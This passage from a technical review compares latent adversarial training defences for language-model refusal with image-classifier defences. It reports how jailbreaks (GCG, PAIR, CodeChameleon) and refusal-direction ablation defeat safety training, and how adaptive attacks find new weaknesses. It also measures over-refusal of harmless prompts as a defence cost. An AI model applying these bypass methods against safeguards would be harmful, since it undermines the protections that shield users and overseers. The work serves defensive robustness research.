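Yi and colleagues used one judge, while Yu and colleagues averaged three, which may explain some of the differences in the starting rates. Yi and colleagues were also testing ReFAT as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. But PAIR kept most of its success on two of their three models, which fits the prediction from image classifiers that training on a shared perturbation protects least against attacks tailored to each input. On a fourth model, Qwen2-7B, ReFAT barely helped against either attack, with PAIR's success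 rate falling from 84.2% to 81.1% and GCG's from 24.5% to 21.4%.

Testing only with GCG would have made Yi and colleagues' Llama-3 ReFAT model look much safer than it was. They also ran Adaptive Attack, which combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens and, despite its name, had not been adapted to ReFAT. On requests from HarmBench, Adaptive Attack succeeded 88.1% of the time against the ReFAT model and 91.8% against the undefended model, while GCG never succeeded against the ReFAT model. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, Adaptive Attack succeeded against the ReFAT model 65.0% of the time and GCG 7.0%.

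Other teams have reproduced LAT's robustness more successfully. Coalson and Hong tested it on five models, running new GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks against each one. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 17.5% to 4.5%, and PAIR's from 18.5% to 5.5%. The average success rate across all five models and six attacks was 2.1%. PAIR was again the main exception, succeeding 15.0% and 17.5% of the time on the two Gemma 2 models.

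### Is ablation close to the worst perturbation?

ReFAT doesn't search for the worst perturbation, so its protection against perturbations other than ablation depends on how well ablation approximates the worst one. Yu and colleagues claim that it does approximate the worst case. To test this, they took harmful requests that a model refused, added a vector of length one to the residual stream at every layer, and scored how much the model still preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. For each request, they ranked the effect of the refusal direction against the effects of 99 random vectors of the same length. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

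Comparing a vector with random ones is a weak test in so many dimensions. For a small perturbation, the effect on the score is roughly proportional to the cosine between the perturbation and the most damaging direction. In Llama-3-8B, the largest such cosine among 99 random vectors would be only about 0.04, so a vector could beat all 99 with only about 4% of the effect of the most damaging vector of the same length. A fair comparison would use PGD to search for a damaging vector of that length, as LAT does.

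The result also covers only part of what ReFAT does. In Llama-3-8B, ReFAT ablates directions from layer 8 onwards during training, but only those from the last few layers ranked near the top.

The formulas as printed add the refusal direction rather than subtracting it, which should make refusal more likely. They also define the score as the log-probability of refusal divided by that of compliance. Both log-probabilities are negative, so the score falls as refusal becomes more likely. Taken literally, the test would rank a vector as highly damaging because it strengthens refusal. These may be errors in the write-up that are not in the code.

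The LAT model's failure under ablation is some indirect evidence that training on one kind of perturbation can give little protection against another. LAT uses a gradient search to choose its training perturbations. If ablation had been close to the worst change within LAT's size limit, and the search had worked well, the model should have learned to resist it. So either ablation exceeds that limit or the search failed to find it.

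### How the boundary can move

A small example shows how training on ablation can succeed on its own terms and add little robustness. Suppose activations have two numbers, and a model refuses when **w**·**h** exceeds 1. A harmful prompt sits at **h** = (4, 2). At first **w** = (1, 0), so the model looks only at the first number. The distance from the prompt to the boundary is

$$\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}-1}{\|\mathbf{w}\|} = \frac{4-1}{1} = 3$$

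Removing the first number gives (0, 2), which scores 0, so the model complies. Training the model to refuse at (0, 2) might then give **w** = (1, 1).

| | **w** = (1, 0) | **w** = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the harmful prompt | 4 | 6 |
| Score after removing the first number | 0 | 2 |
| Distance to the boundary | 3 | 3.54 |
| Score of a harmless prompt at (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing the first number no longer works, because the score is still above 1. But the boundary is only 18% further away than before, in a new direction, and an attacker can reach it by lowering both numbers by 2.5. The attacker can also ablate the new direction. Removing the part of (4, 2) that lies along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which scores 0. The model also now refuses the harmless prompt at (0, 1.5), which it used to answer.

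The trainer could have gained more distance by keeping **w** = (1, 0) and lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.4. The boundary would then be 3.6 away, and the model would still answer the harmless prompt, but ablating the first number would work just as well as before. Similarly, the LAT model resisted GCG better than ReFAT did but was still vulnerable to ablation.

The example also shows how a test can miss the new weakness. Training changed how the model uses its activations but not the activations themselves, so the difference in means would still point the same way. An attacker who recomputed it would get the old direction, find that ablating it fails, and might conclude that no single direction controls refusal. Finding (1, 1) requires a search based on the model's output. Training a real model also changes its activations, but an attacker could still make the same mistake.

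Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, ran such a search on a Llama-3.2-1B model they had trained with their own version of ReFAT. They used gradients to find the one direction whose removal most reduced refusal while keeping answers to harmless prompts close to normal. Removing one direction reduced refusals of harmful prompts almost as much in the ReFAT model (from 100% to 60.0%) as in the original model (from 98.2% to 53.0%).

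When the researchers instead used differences in means, recomputing them after each removal, ReFAT looked stronger. They had to remove 9 or 12 directions, depending on how long they had trained the model, before refusals fell clearly below 30%, compared with four for the original model. But in a smaller matched experiment, after they removed each model's first direction, the model with ordinary refusal training still refused 98.0% of harmful prompts, while the one with ReFAT refused 87.8%. Each result comes from one training run of a small model, so the exact numbers could easily change.

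Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that robustness from methods like ReFAT depends on the estimate of the direction used in training. An attacker with the weights can estimate another direction from different prompts, another layer or another token. ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four steps, but this only partly answers the objection, because it tracks changes in the model without changing how the direction is estimated. Brugere and colleagues consider attackers who edit a model's weights, whereas someone who can only write prompts can't choose a direction so freely. Robustness to jailbreaks depends on whether a prompt can push activations far enough along any direction that still controls refusal.

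### The cost in refused harmless requests

For harmless prompts like the one in the example, Yu and colleagues report no increase in over-refusal on XSTest with Llama-3-8B, and their ReFAT models refused at most six of 5,700 MMLU questions. But few exam questions look like harmful requests, and the models that scored XSTest were built to judge whether an answer is safe, not whether it is a refusal.

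Other measurements are less favourable. Yi and colleagues used 130 prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The undefended Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them, their ReFAT model 29.2%, and a targeted LAT model 44.6%. Merchan and colleagues found that ReFAT raised refusals of harmless prompts from 7.8% to 23.8%. Coalson and Hong report that LAT reduced the share of XSTest prompts answered from 98% to 60% for Llama-3-8B and from 72% to 10% for Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2 model's attack success rate is therefore low partly because it refuses nearly anything that looks suspicious.

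Yi and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. Before adversarial training, the deeper-layer activations for harmless prompts that look harmful are mixed in with those for other harmless prompts. After training, they lie between the harmless and harmful groups. The model has learned to refuse without the clearest sign of harm, so it must rely on weaker signs, some of which these prompts share.

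Their method, LATPC, tries to solve this in two stages. The first changes what training removes. For pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the trainer computes the difference between their activations and keeps only the entries that vary least from pair to pair, on the theory that stable differences have more to do with safety. The perturbation is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \lambda\,\mathbf{m}\odot\bar{\mathbf{d}}$$

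where **d̄** is the average difference, **m** is 1 for the entries that the trainer keeps and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and λ sets the strength.

The second stage, called calibration, runs while the trained model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmless but looks harmful, rather than plainly harmless. If that probability is above a low threshold, the method shifts the activation along the classifier's direction just far enough to lower the probability to the threshold. The model should then process the prompt more like an ordinary request.

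Calibration reduced over-refusal but did not remove it. The table gives the share of OR-Bench prompts that each model refused, in percent.

| Model | Undefended | LATPC without calibration | LATPC with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

For Llama-3-8B, the paper's main comparison gives LATPC's refusal rate on harmless requests as 26.2% instead of 36.2%. ReFAT's rate of 29.2% lies between the two figures. The 16.1-point improvement that Yi and colleagues report for calibration matches the higher figure, which would mean that LATPC refused more harmless requests than ReFAT did.

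Calibration could also help attackers. The classifier is trained to separate suspicious-looking harmless prompts from plainly harmless ones, with no harmful prompts in its training data. It may well classify a harmful prompt as suspicious, and the method would then shift that prompt towards the plainly harmless group. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised the success rate of Adaptive Attack from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is hard to explain because calibration is meant to make the model less cautious.

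A simpler remedy is to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model. When Merchan and colleagues added a training term that does this to ReFAT in their matched experiment, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 27.2% to 1.6%, while the model still refused 97.0% of harmful ones. Its MMLU score was 3.7 points below the original model's. Neither ReFAT nor the added term caused this drop alone.

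## Training against many directions

Latent adversarial training changes how a model represents refusal, so it can create new weaknesses while removing old ones. In Merchan and colleagues' ReFAT model, for example, a new search found a single direction whose removal reduced refusal almost as much as in the original model. Several newer methods train against many directions, or many kinds of perturbation, to prevent this.

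### What LAT does to the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one trained with perturbed token embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each version, they computed a refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They then ablated that direction in every layer while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. They also ablated directions computed from one version in another version. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, so a higher number means a more robust model.

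| Version | Own direction ablated | Original model's direction ablated | LAT model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude from the first column that LAT made the model more vulnerable to losing its own direction. The LAT model did much worse than the model trained on perturbed embeddings. But it was only 3.5 points below the original model, and its 95% confidence interval (13.7 to 20.1) overlaps the original's (16.9 to 23.9).

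Another explanation for the low figure is that LAT may have made the refusal direction easier to estimate without making refusal more fragile. In the last column, the LAT model's direction removed refusal more effectively than any other direction in all three versions, but the LAT model withstood it better than the original model did. The direction also works in the original model, so LAT can't have replaced the old refusal mechanism with an unrelated one. Ablation still worked best at layer 14, so the mechanism doesn't seem to have moved to other layers either.

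The researchers used singular value decomposition to see how widely each model spreads the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. This method splits a set of vectors into perpendicular components and measures how much of the variation lies along each. The first two components accounted for 54% and 20% of the variation in the LAT model, 49% and 5% in the original model, and 44% and 5% in the model trained on perturbed embeddings.

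Abbas and colleagues call the LAT model's encoding more concentrated because its first two components account for about three quarters of the variation. But most of the change is in the second component, so one could also say that LAT spread the difference over two directions instead of one. They didn't ablate the second component separately, which would have shown whether it helps produce refusals.

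Coalson and Hong ablated directions in four models trained with the targeted form of LAT. They used both the difference in means and a direction found by Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each LAT model fulfilled and PAIR's success rate on the same models.

| LAT model | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated | PAIR |
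|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.5 | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5 | 37.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 17.5 |

LAT made Gemma-2-9B almost immune to ablation, but Llama-3-8B still fulfilled about half of the requests under ablation. PAIR, a rewriting attack, succeeded three times as often on Gemma-2-9B as on Llama-3-8B. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but these two show that the model that better resists ablation can be more vulnerable to a rewriting attack.

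The results for Llama-2-7B look very different from those of Abbas and colleagues, whose LAT model refused only 17% of requests under ablation. The two studies used different forms of LAT and different measures. Abbas and colleagues counted refusals, while the other study counted harmful answers, and an incoherent answer is neither. The 0.0% for Gemma-2-9B therefore doesn't prove that the model kept refusing.

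Estimates for Llama-3-8B with LAT vary widely too. Yu and colleagues measured 45.0% success under ablation, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports 91.0%. These figures all show a serious weakness, but its size depends heavily on which direction, requests and judge researchers use.

A model can also resist ablation by refusing too much. Coalson and Hong tested training a model to refuse after a harmful opening, without using ablation during training. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced attack success under ablation from 92.0% to 2.0%, but the resulting model answered only 26% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

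### Ablation at random layers and tokens

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablates one fixed refusal direction in a random pattern. For each training example the trainer first selects layers at random, then selects tokens at random within those layers:

$$\mathbf{h}'_{l,t} = \mathbf{h}_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{l,t}$$

Here *Q* and *M* are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. With the recommended *p* of 0.5, the trainer ablates each activation a quarter of the time. The model therefore has to refuse when the signal disappears in some layers, or partway through an answer. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal.

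The study tested each component separately, so it gives unusually direct evidence about what ablation contributes. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

| Training | Direction ablated | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 24.0 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| LAT | 91.0 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmful openings only | 77.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 |
| Ablation only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 |
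| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Training with ablation alone made the model immune to ablation, but GCG still succeeded half the time. This is a problem for the convergence claim, because if GCG worked only by suppressing the refusal direction, a model that no longer needed that direction should have resisted GCG. GCG searches for prompts that make the model begin with a compliant phrase, and this may have kept working after the direction stopped mattering. That would explain why the model also needed training on harmful openings.

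The LAT model showed the opposite pattern, as in Yu and colleagues' tests. The CodeAttack results give the strongest support for training on ablation, which reduced the attack's success far more than LAT or training on harmful openings did. On Mistral-7B, however, DeepRefusal only reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 86.5% to 73.5%.

DeepRefusal's protection against ablation also depended on which direction was ablated. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the original model's direction never produced a harmful answer, but ablating the trained model's own direction did so 36.9% of the time. Retrained image classifiers likewise resisted old perturbations better than recomputed ones.

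*Beyond Surface Alignment* also tested directions produced by Wollschläger and colleagues' method to be orthogonal to, or independent of, the usual one. None worked against DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B, which suggests that training on one direction protected the model against others. But when Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on the same model, ablation succeeded 16.0% of the time using the difference-in-means direction and 37.5% using an optimised one. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 1.0% and 2.5%, which indicates less weakness than the original study had found.

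The protection also makes the model somewhat less useful. DeepRefusal lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a conversation test from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and the model refused 29% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That refusal rate ranged from 20% when training used no ablation to 49.5% when *p* was 1.

### Removing one direction after another

Coalson and Hong designed their own method around an engineering principle. A fail-closed system denies access when a part breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. In their terms, ordinary language models are fail-open, because losing one signal is enough to make them comply. They train a model to keep refusing after losing several signals:

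1. Use Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient search to find a refusal direction.
2. Add it to a list, and ablate every direction on the list while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse under this ablation, while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then keep the version that does best on 50 held-out harmful prompts.

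Ablating the directions one by one would not work cleanly if they overlapped. The trainer therefore computes a matrix **Q** whose columns are perpendicular, have length one and span all the directions found so far, and removes everything in that span:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

In the earlier two-number example, training on ablation moved the model from reading the first number to reading the sum of both. A second round of fail-closed training would find the direction of the sum and remove it along with the direction of the first number. That would erase both numbers, so the model could only learn to refuse by using a third number.

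Coalson and Hong ablated all ten directions from their Llama-3-8B model at once to test whether the resulting mechanisms can replace one another. Attack success rose from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison variant, they ablated only the newest direction in each round, which allows the model to rely on older ones again. Ablating the ten directions found for that variant raised attack success to 97%.

Both versions had five directions that noticeably increased refusals of harmless requests when added. A model can therefore have several directions that cause refusal without real redundancy, and ordinary models do. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating the whole list gave a jailbreak success rate one fifth of that from ablating only the newest direction.

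The 1% figure comes from a lenient test, because training had used those same ten directions as perturbations. When Coalson and Hong attacked the finished Llama-3-8B model by ablating a single optimised direction, it fulfilled 17.0% of harmful requests. Ablating one direction outside the training set can therefore elicit more harmful compliance than ablating the whole set of ten. Ablating the difference in means had no effect, so testing only that direction would not have revealed the weakness.

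The last five directions on the list also had almost no natural activity on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have pushed refusal into non-linear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't find.

### How fail-closed models compare with LAT

Across Coalson and Hong's six jailbreaks and five models, fail-closed models fulfilled 1.64% of harmful requests on average, compared with 2.08% for LAT and 3.25% for DeepRefusal. The difference from LAT was just short of statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. That calculation resamples only the prompts, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

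The two defenses differ more on individual attacks than on average. Across the five models, PAIR succeeded 2.3% of the time against fail-closed training and 9.3% against LAT, while FlipAttack succeeded 5.0% of the time against fail-closed training and 0.2% against LAT. Nearly all of FlipAttack's successes against fail-closed training were on Gemma-2-9B, where it worked on 21.5% of requests, down from 82.0% for the undefended model. Ablating either kind of direction in the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B had produced no harmful answers, so FlipAttack must have done something to that model that removing one direction does not.

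Fail-closed training has a clearer advantage in usefulness. Its models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 77.6% for LAT. These figures average the results on a set of ordinary instructions and on XSTest. On XSTest alone, the fail-closed models averaged 79.6%, compared with 61.2% for LAT, but they had been trained on 200 other XSTest prompts. Fail-closed training also needs only about two forward and two backward passes per training step, while LAT needs 11 of each.

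Some of the gain comes from the training data. Coalson and Hong had each model write its own refusals and helpful answers, because text from another model might teach it a new style rather than a new way to refuse. On Gemma-2-2B, using fixed answers instead nearly doubled the attack success rate. The comparison with LAT therefore doesn't measure the effect of redundancy alone.

Coalson and Hong measured how jailbreaks affect the five active directions in a fail-closed Llama-3-8B. GCG lowered all five by 10–15%. AutoDAN and PAIR lowered the first two by 53–58% and the other three by 25–45%. They conclude that no attack suppresses every direction at once, so some remain active to produce a refusal.

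However, every attack weakened every active direction, some by half. Almost all of these attacks also failed, so the measurements give little idea of how a successful jailbreak would work. An attacker would only need to lower the directions' combined effect below the level the model needs to refuse, which wouldn't require bringing every direction to zero.

Coalson and Hong optimised GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR anew against every defended model, including the fail-closed ones. The other three attacks use fixed templates or rewrite requests without using the target model. Coalson and Hong ran the attacks with default or published settings and did not adapt them to the defence. The fail-closed models did worse under repeated sampling and, in some cases, when the attacker wrote the opening of the answer.

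### Perturbations that cause different kinds of failure

Fail-closed training still uses ablation, which Chen and colleagues criticise for producing mostly plain compliance. Their method, target-free LAT, searches for perturbations that make the model misbehave in varied ways. It builds on an idea from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), whose method learns perturbations of an early layer that cause large changes in later ones. Nobody has to specify the resulting behaviour. Some of the perturbations override safety training.

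Chen and colleagues learn 64 vectors at once. They add each vector **v**ₖ, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations at layer 10 and measure the average change at layer 20 over a batch of eight harmful prompts:

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{h}^{(20)}(x;\ \mathbf{h}^{(10)}+\lambda \mathbf{v}_k) - \mathbf{h}^{(20)}(x)\big], \qquad \mathbf{C} = [\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_{64}]$$

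The search then adjusts the vectors to maximise the nuclear norm of **C**, which is the sum of its singular values. This favours changes that are large and different from one another. Suppose two vectors each cause a change of length 3. If both changes are (3, 0), the nuclear norm is about 4.2. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 6. Averaging over prompts also favours vectors with a consistent effect, because changes that point different ways on different prompts cancel out.

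In one run, random starting vectors produced harmful answers 17% of the time, and two steps of the search raised this to 72%. Different learned vectors led to role-play, code, other languages or plain compliance. The trainer then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts and treat harmless ones much as the original model does, even when any of these vectors is applied.

The biggest improvement was on CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code. The table shows an automatic judge's average harmfulness score for this attack, so lower is better.

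| Model | Undefended | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 8.9 |

The earlier methods all greatly reduced the scores for GCG and translated prompts but hardly affected CodeChameleon. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that a model needs training against different kinds of harmful behaviour. However, code-based attacks are not all alike, since *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that DeepRefusal almost eliminated CodeAttack on Llama-3-8B.

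Target-free LAT improved less against TAP, which rewrites each request repeatedly. On Qwen2.5-7B, TAP scored 11.6 against it, compared with 12.7 against the best earlier method and 34.3 without a defence. TAP was the most successful attack against target-free LAT on both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. As with ReFAT, tailored rewriting was harder to defend against.

Over-refusal still rose in every model. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of harmless prompts before training and 19.5% afterwards, compared with 38.4% after targeted LAT.

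### Diversity or number of directions

To test whether variety causes the improvement, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in four ways: without perturbations, with one targeted perturbation, with 512 learned vectors, and with the 64 of those vectors that differed most. The 64 vectors protected the model as well as all 512, and both sets protected it better than the single perturbation. They call this causal evidence that covering different behaviours matters more than the number of directions.

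The experiment shows that most of the 512 vectors were unnecessary, but not that the 64 had to be diverse, because there was no comparison with 64 randomly chosen or similar vectors. In a separate test, robustness improved considerably as the number of vectors rose from 16 to 64 and only slightly after that. Perhaps any 64 of the learned vectors would have been enough. The CodeChameleon results are better evidence that coverage matters, since target-free LAT improved most on a kind of attack that the other methods had barely helped against.

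Chen and colleagues do not mention, when describing their experiments, optimising the attacks again for each defended model. If they reused prompts built for the original models, the GCG and AutoDAN scores could make all the defences look stronger than they are. The CodeChameleon scores would be less affected, because that attack does not tune its prompts to a particular model.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses a similar search but does not change the language model's weights. It starts from the model's activations on harmful requests that it refuses, and learns perturbations that turn those activations into simulated jailbroken states. It then trains a separate steering mechanism to push such states back towards refusal while having little effect on harmless prompts. The search and the steering mechanism are trained against each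 other, as in adversarial training.

Across three models and six kinds of jailbreak, attack success was mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy, and the paper offers this as an explanation for the growing robustness. This is a correlation over the course of training, so coverage and robustness could both have risen for some other reason.

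Prompts optimised against this defence roughly doubled the harm score, but most of the protection remained. According to Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), a third-party summary, harmfulness scores on Mistral-7B under ordinary attacks were 63.3 without the defence and 7.1 with it. The score rose to 12.6 when GCG was optimised against the defended model, and to 15.5 when it was also optimised to avoid the steering.

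### Why ordinary models lack redundancy

The way developers write refusals may explain why ordinary models depend on so few directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to its training. The model's refusals tend to start with the same words, and the updates that teach it the first token of a refusal account for much of the direction. Repetitive openings push the model's activations in similar ways, which concentrates refusal in a few dimensions.

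Labunets then trained models on refusals with more varied openings and measured the stable rank of the resulting changes. For singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank equals 1 when every change lies along one direction and rises as the changes spread out. Varied openings could raise it, and they made refusal harder to remove by ablation. The work covers one small model and tests ablation, not jailbreak prompts, but it suggests an addition to the other methods that would take few extra resources.

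It also suggests that jailbreaks converge partly because of how developers train refusal. If so, convergence is a property of current models, and an attack may work in another way once training removes that property. GCG did so against the model trained only on ablation, and FlipAttack apparently did so against the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B. Training on the shared direction is still useful, since it greatly reduced CodeAttack's success, but the best results came from adding harmful openings, further directions or more varied perturbations.

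None of these methods covers every direction that controls refusal. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* reports an attack that edits activations and raised the rate of harmful answers from 6% to over 70% across 12 hardened models, including some built to resist such manipulation. An attack of this kind doesn't measure jailbreak risk, but it shows that a model can resist one set of perturbations and still be highly vulnerable to another.

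Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also limited, because adding a vector explores only straight lines near an existing activation, whereas real jailbreaks probably produce activations in more complicated patterns. Coalson and Hong tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters, none of which were trained to reason at length before answering. They warn that reasoning models may refuse through non-linear mechanisms, in which case a method that finds and removes directions might not work on them.

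## The record of defences in image classification

Language-model researchers have only a few years of experience with latent adversarial training, but image researchers have published defences for over a decade, and other teams have attacked many of them. The results of these attacks show how often a defence that looked strong at publication stayed strong. Most of these defences target per-input perturbations, which are harder to resist than universal ones.

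### Four rounds of re-testing

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the ten detectors described in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. An attacker who knew about the detector in use could evade any of the ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker didn't know they were there.

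One of the detectors was a network trained to put altered images of digits in a separate class. It caught 98.5% of the alterations when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, with alterations only 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. These were all the defences there that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but had no mathematical proof. Six failed completely and one failed partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

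By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. Most added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen research teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They found that defenders often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

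Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four different attacks on each image and counts the network as successful only if all four fail. They ran it on 49 networks, and 48 did worse than their papers had reported. Thirteen scored more than 10 percentage points below their reported accuracy, and eight of those scored more than 30 points below.

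| Sample | Number tested | Number that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors, 2017 | 10 | 0 |
| Defences from one conference, 2018 | 9 | 2 |
| Defences from three conferences, 2020 | 13 | 0 |
| Networks tested with AutoAttack, 2020 | 49 | 36 lost 10 points or less |

The last row looks much better partly because many of the 49 networks used adversarial training. The test was also more lenient, because AutoAttack is not tailored to each network. AutoAttack reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. A longer search later reduced it to 7.4%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

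### Which defences get re-tested

These counts may overstate the share of published defences that fail, because teams that try and fail to break a defence often have nothing to publish. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) add in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers rarely count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many at once.

In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Their automated search of ten years of papers found 1,652 that might propose a defence, although some of these were false positives. They narrowed the list to 211 clearly distinct defences with public code, and could run the code from only 46 of them. The known failures are therefore a small part of the literature, but most of the other defences have not passed a hard test.

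Selection is less of a problem within the four studies. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers on their topic, and Athalye and colleagues covered every defence that met their criteria at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues report on every defence they initially chose, but they chose only one for each basic idea, which leaves out the many variants of adversarial training. Croce and Hein could not get every network they asked for. If researchers with weak defences were less willing to share them, the 49 networks would make the field look better than it was.

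The record is therefore discouraging for new kinds of defence that only their inventors have tested, but much less so for variants of adversarial training.

### Why the defences had looked strong

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the loss. A defence can stop such an attack by removing the network's errors, or by making the gradient useless while leaving the errors in place. Athalye and colleagues call the second effect obfuscated gradients and found it in seven of the nine defences they examined. Some of these used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some involved such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

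Even a trivial change can have this effect, as Croce and Hein point out. Take a network with two classes, whose scores are *z*₁ for the correct class and *z*₂ for the wrong one. With *p*₁ for the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L = (1-p_1)\,(\nabla z_2 - \nabla z_1)$$

If the scores are 3 and 1, *p*₁ is about 0.88. Multiplying every score by 10 changes none of the network's decisions, including its mistakes. But it brings *p*₁ within a few billionths of 1 and makes the gradient about six million times smaller, so a computer may round it to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, an attack that used this loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

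Obfuscated gradients often leave warning signs. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. If the attacker without full access does better, the full-access attack is probably failing because of obfuscated gradients rather than because the network is robust. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros to prevent attackers from making tiny adjustments. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' own attack, but images altered to fool a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then reduced it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

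A defence can be unsound even if it shows no warning signs of gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual list of signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test, misses some cases.

### Why adversarial training did better

Adversarial training removes errors instead of hiding them, but only the errors that the trainer's search can find. A network trained with a weak search may resist only weak attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a network trained with a one-step search correctly classified 84.89% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images but none under AutoAttack. A better one-step method scored 79.81% on unmodified images and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Thermometer encoding also resisted only weak attacks,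 because its inventors trained the network against their own weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. These results are a reason for concern about ReFAT, which does no search.

The claims made for adversarial training were modest and roughly accurate. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 47.04% under attack, which AutoAttack lowered to 44.04%. It classified 87.14% of unmodified images correctly, so an attacker could still make it fail on about half of the images it normally got right. The other ICLR 2018 defence that held up kept about 15% accuracy under perturbations half as large, and its inventors had claimed only slightly more.

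The protection also depends on how the trainer measures perturbations. Athalye and colleagues note that training only against perturbations with a cap on the change to each pixel gives limited robustness to perturbations capped by another measure, such as the total change across the image.

### Latent adversarial training for images

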